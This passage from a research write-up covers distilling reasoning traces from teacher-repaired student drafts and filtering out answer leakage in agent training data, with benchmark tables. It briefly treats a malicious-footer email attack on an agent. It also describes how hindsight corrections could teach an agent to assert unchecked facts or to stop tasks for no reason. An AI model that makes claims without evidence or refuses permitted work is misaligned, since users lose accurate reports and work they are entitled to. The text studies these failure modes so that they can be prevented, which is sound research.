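The student writes four drafts for each question, and ReDiST picks the most promising one. If that draft's answer is right, a 14B teacher improves the reasoning without receiving the answer separately. If it is wrong, the teacher also receives the right answer, but the prompt calls it "a checking hint, not evidence" and forbids inventing facts to justify it. An untrained copy of the student then reads each version of the reasoning. ReDiST keeps the version that makes the correct answer most probable, provided that the copy gives that answer. If no repair passes, as happened for 621 of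 1,625 failed drafts, the student trains on the answer alone.

The table shows the percentage of questions that an 8B student answered exactly correctly. The student's training questions came only from MuSiQue, so the other two tests measure transfer.

| Training traces | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| The student's best drafts, unedited | 55.2 | 57.7 | 55.0 |
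| New traces by the teacher, without the draft | 55.4 | 48.3 | 57.0 |
| Correct drafts improved, failed drafts left alone | 57.7 | 62.6 | 57.6 |
| Correct drafts improved, failed drafts repaired | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

In the third row, the same teacher had the same documents and access to answers but did not see the student's draft. On 2Wiki, the resulting student scored 20 points lower than with full ReDiST and slightly lower than before training. With 1,000 test questions, noise could explain a difference of 2 or 3 points, but not 20. The student therefore learned much more from edited versions of its own drafts than from trajectories the teacher wrote without seeing them.

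When a draft was already correct, the teacher mostly changed only about 1% of the tokens, compared with 30% when it repaired a failed draft. The repaired traces stayed fairly close to the student's writing, which may be why they worked. The teacher can also see from the draft where the student went wrong, and the experiment does not separate these two advantages.

Stronger teachers were not clearly better. An untrained 8B teacher gave 67.0% on 2Wiki, close to the 14B teacher's 68.6%, while a 26B teacher from another model family gave 62.4%. The 26B teacher had the highest share of repairs that passed the filter, so that share is a poor basis for choosing a teacher. As in FATE, once a filter had removed the bad repairs, the strength of the model that wrote them mattered less than one might expect.

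ReDiST is consistent with the loss that Lee, Lee and colleagues found, because its teacher must derive the answer from documents the student can also read and is prompted not to announce it. The filter can still pass a trace with a wrong step, since the student's copy is given the documents as well as the trace and may answer correctly anyway.

### Removing facts that the agent could not have known

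In an agent's run, a leaked answer may be a file name, a setting or a number that the agent uses without ever having looked it up. A separate team, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite*, try to remove such leaks from successful terminal runs. One 27B model plays all the roles:

1. A planner turns a successful run into a runbook, which lists milestones, useful checks and common mistakes but must not contain the finished solution.
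2. A critic sees only the public task and the runbook, and rejects runbooks that give away too much.
3. An executor solves the task again from the beginning, with the runbook as private guidance.
4. The model flags any value in the new run that the agent could not have derived from the task or the environment. The researchers discard runs with such values.
5. They delete the runbook and train on the successful runs that remain.

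In the terminal experiments, for example, a run fails the fourth step if the executor writes port 8080 before reading any file that contains that number. A run that opens the settings file first can be kept.

The method turned 2,001 successful runs into 11,094 rewritten ones. On Terminal-Bench 2, the model's average success rate was 51.7% before training, 43.8% after training on the original runs, and 70.1% after training on the rewritten ones. The rewritten set was over five times as large and used only the tool format of the final test, while many of the original runs came from other agent software. These results support the whole procedure but don't show how much the removal of leaked values contributed.

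### Hindsight in the email example

Even in the original footer attack, where the agent can see everything it needs, a corrector that has read the checker's feedback might begin the repair with "this message contains a malicious footer" before the agent has opened the message. The outcome is correct and every tool call is safe, so FATE's checker could give the repair a full score. A student trained on this repair without the feedback would learn to claim that messages contain malicious footers before opening them.

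The risk is greater when the user asks the assistant to send the price list to a company and it later turns out that the company never signed a confidentiality agreement. The corrector could repair the run in several ways:

| Correction | What the agent can see | Likely lesson |
|---|---|---|
| States that the company has not signed, and stops | Nothing that supports the claim | Stop at some fixed rate, as in the averaging argument |
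| Opens the company's record, reads "not signed", and stops | The record | Look up the company, then decide |
| Finds no record and asks the user | That the record is missing | Ask when the answer is unavailable |

A check like the one in Recursive Self-Rewrite would catch the first correction, because "has not signed" appears nowhere in the request or the tool outputs. Developers could require every factual claim behind a decision to match something earlier in the run.

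Such a check would miss hindsight that affects which records the agent opens. If developers repair only the runs that went wrong, the agent in the training data opens company records only when they contain a reason to stop. The student may then learn to stop whenever it opens a record, whatever the record contains. The training data should therefore include runs in which the agent opens the record, reads "signed" and sends the file.

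*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* provides part of such a contrast. It uses 270 runs from a teacher with safety requirements and 270 from a teacher without them, on the same 30 tasks. The safe teacher took about 14% more steps because it followed the safety policy. The student could learn from those extra steps what to check.

Developers can also test a correction before they train on it by giving another copy of the corrector the same run, cut off before the decision and with no information about the outcome. If the copy usually looks up the company and stops, the correction probably rests on evidence the agent could have used. If it usually sends the file, the evidence may be too hard to notice or may not be there, and the developers should add a lookup or a question to the user, or leave the correction out of the training data.
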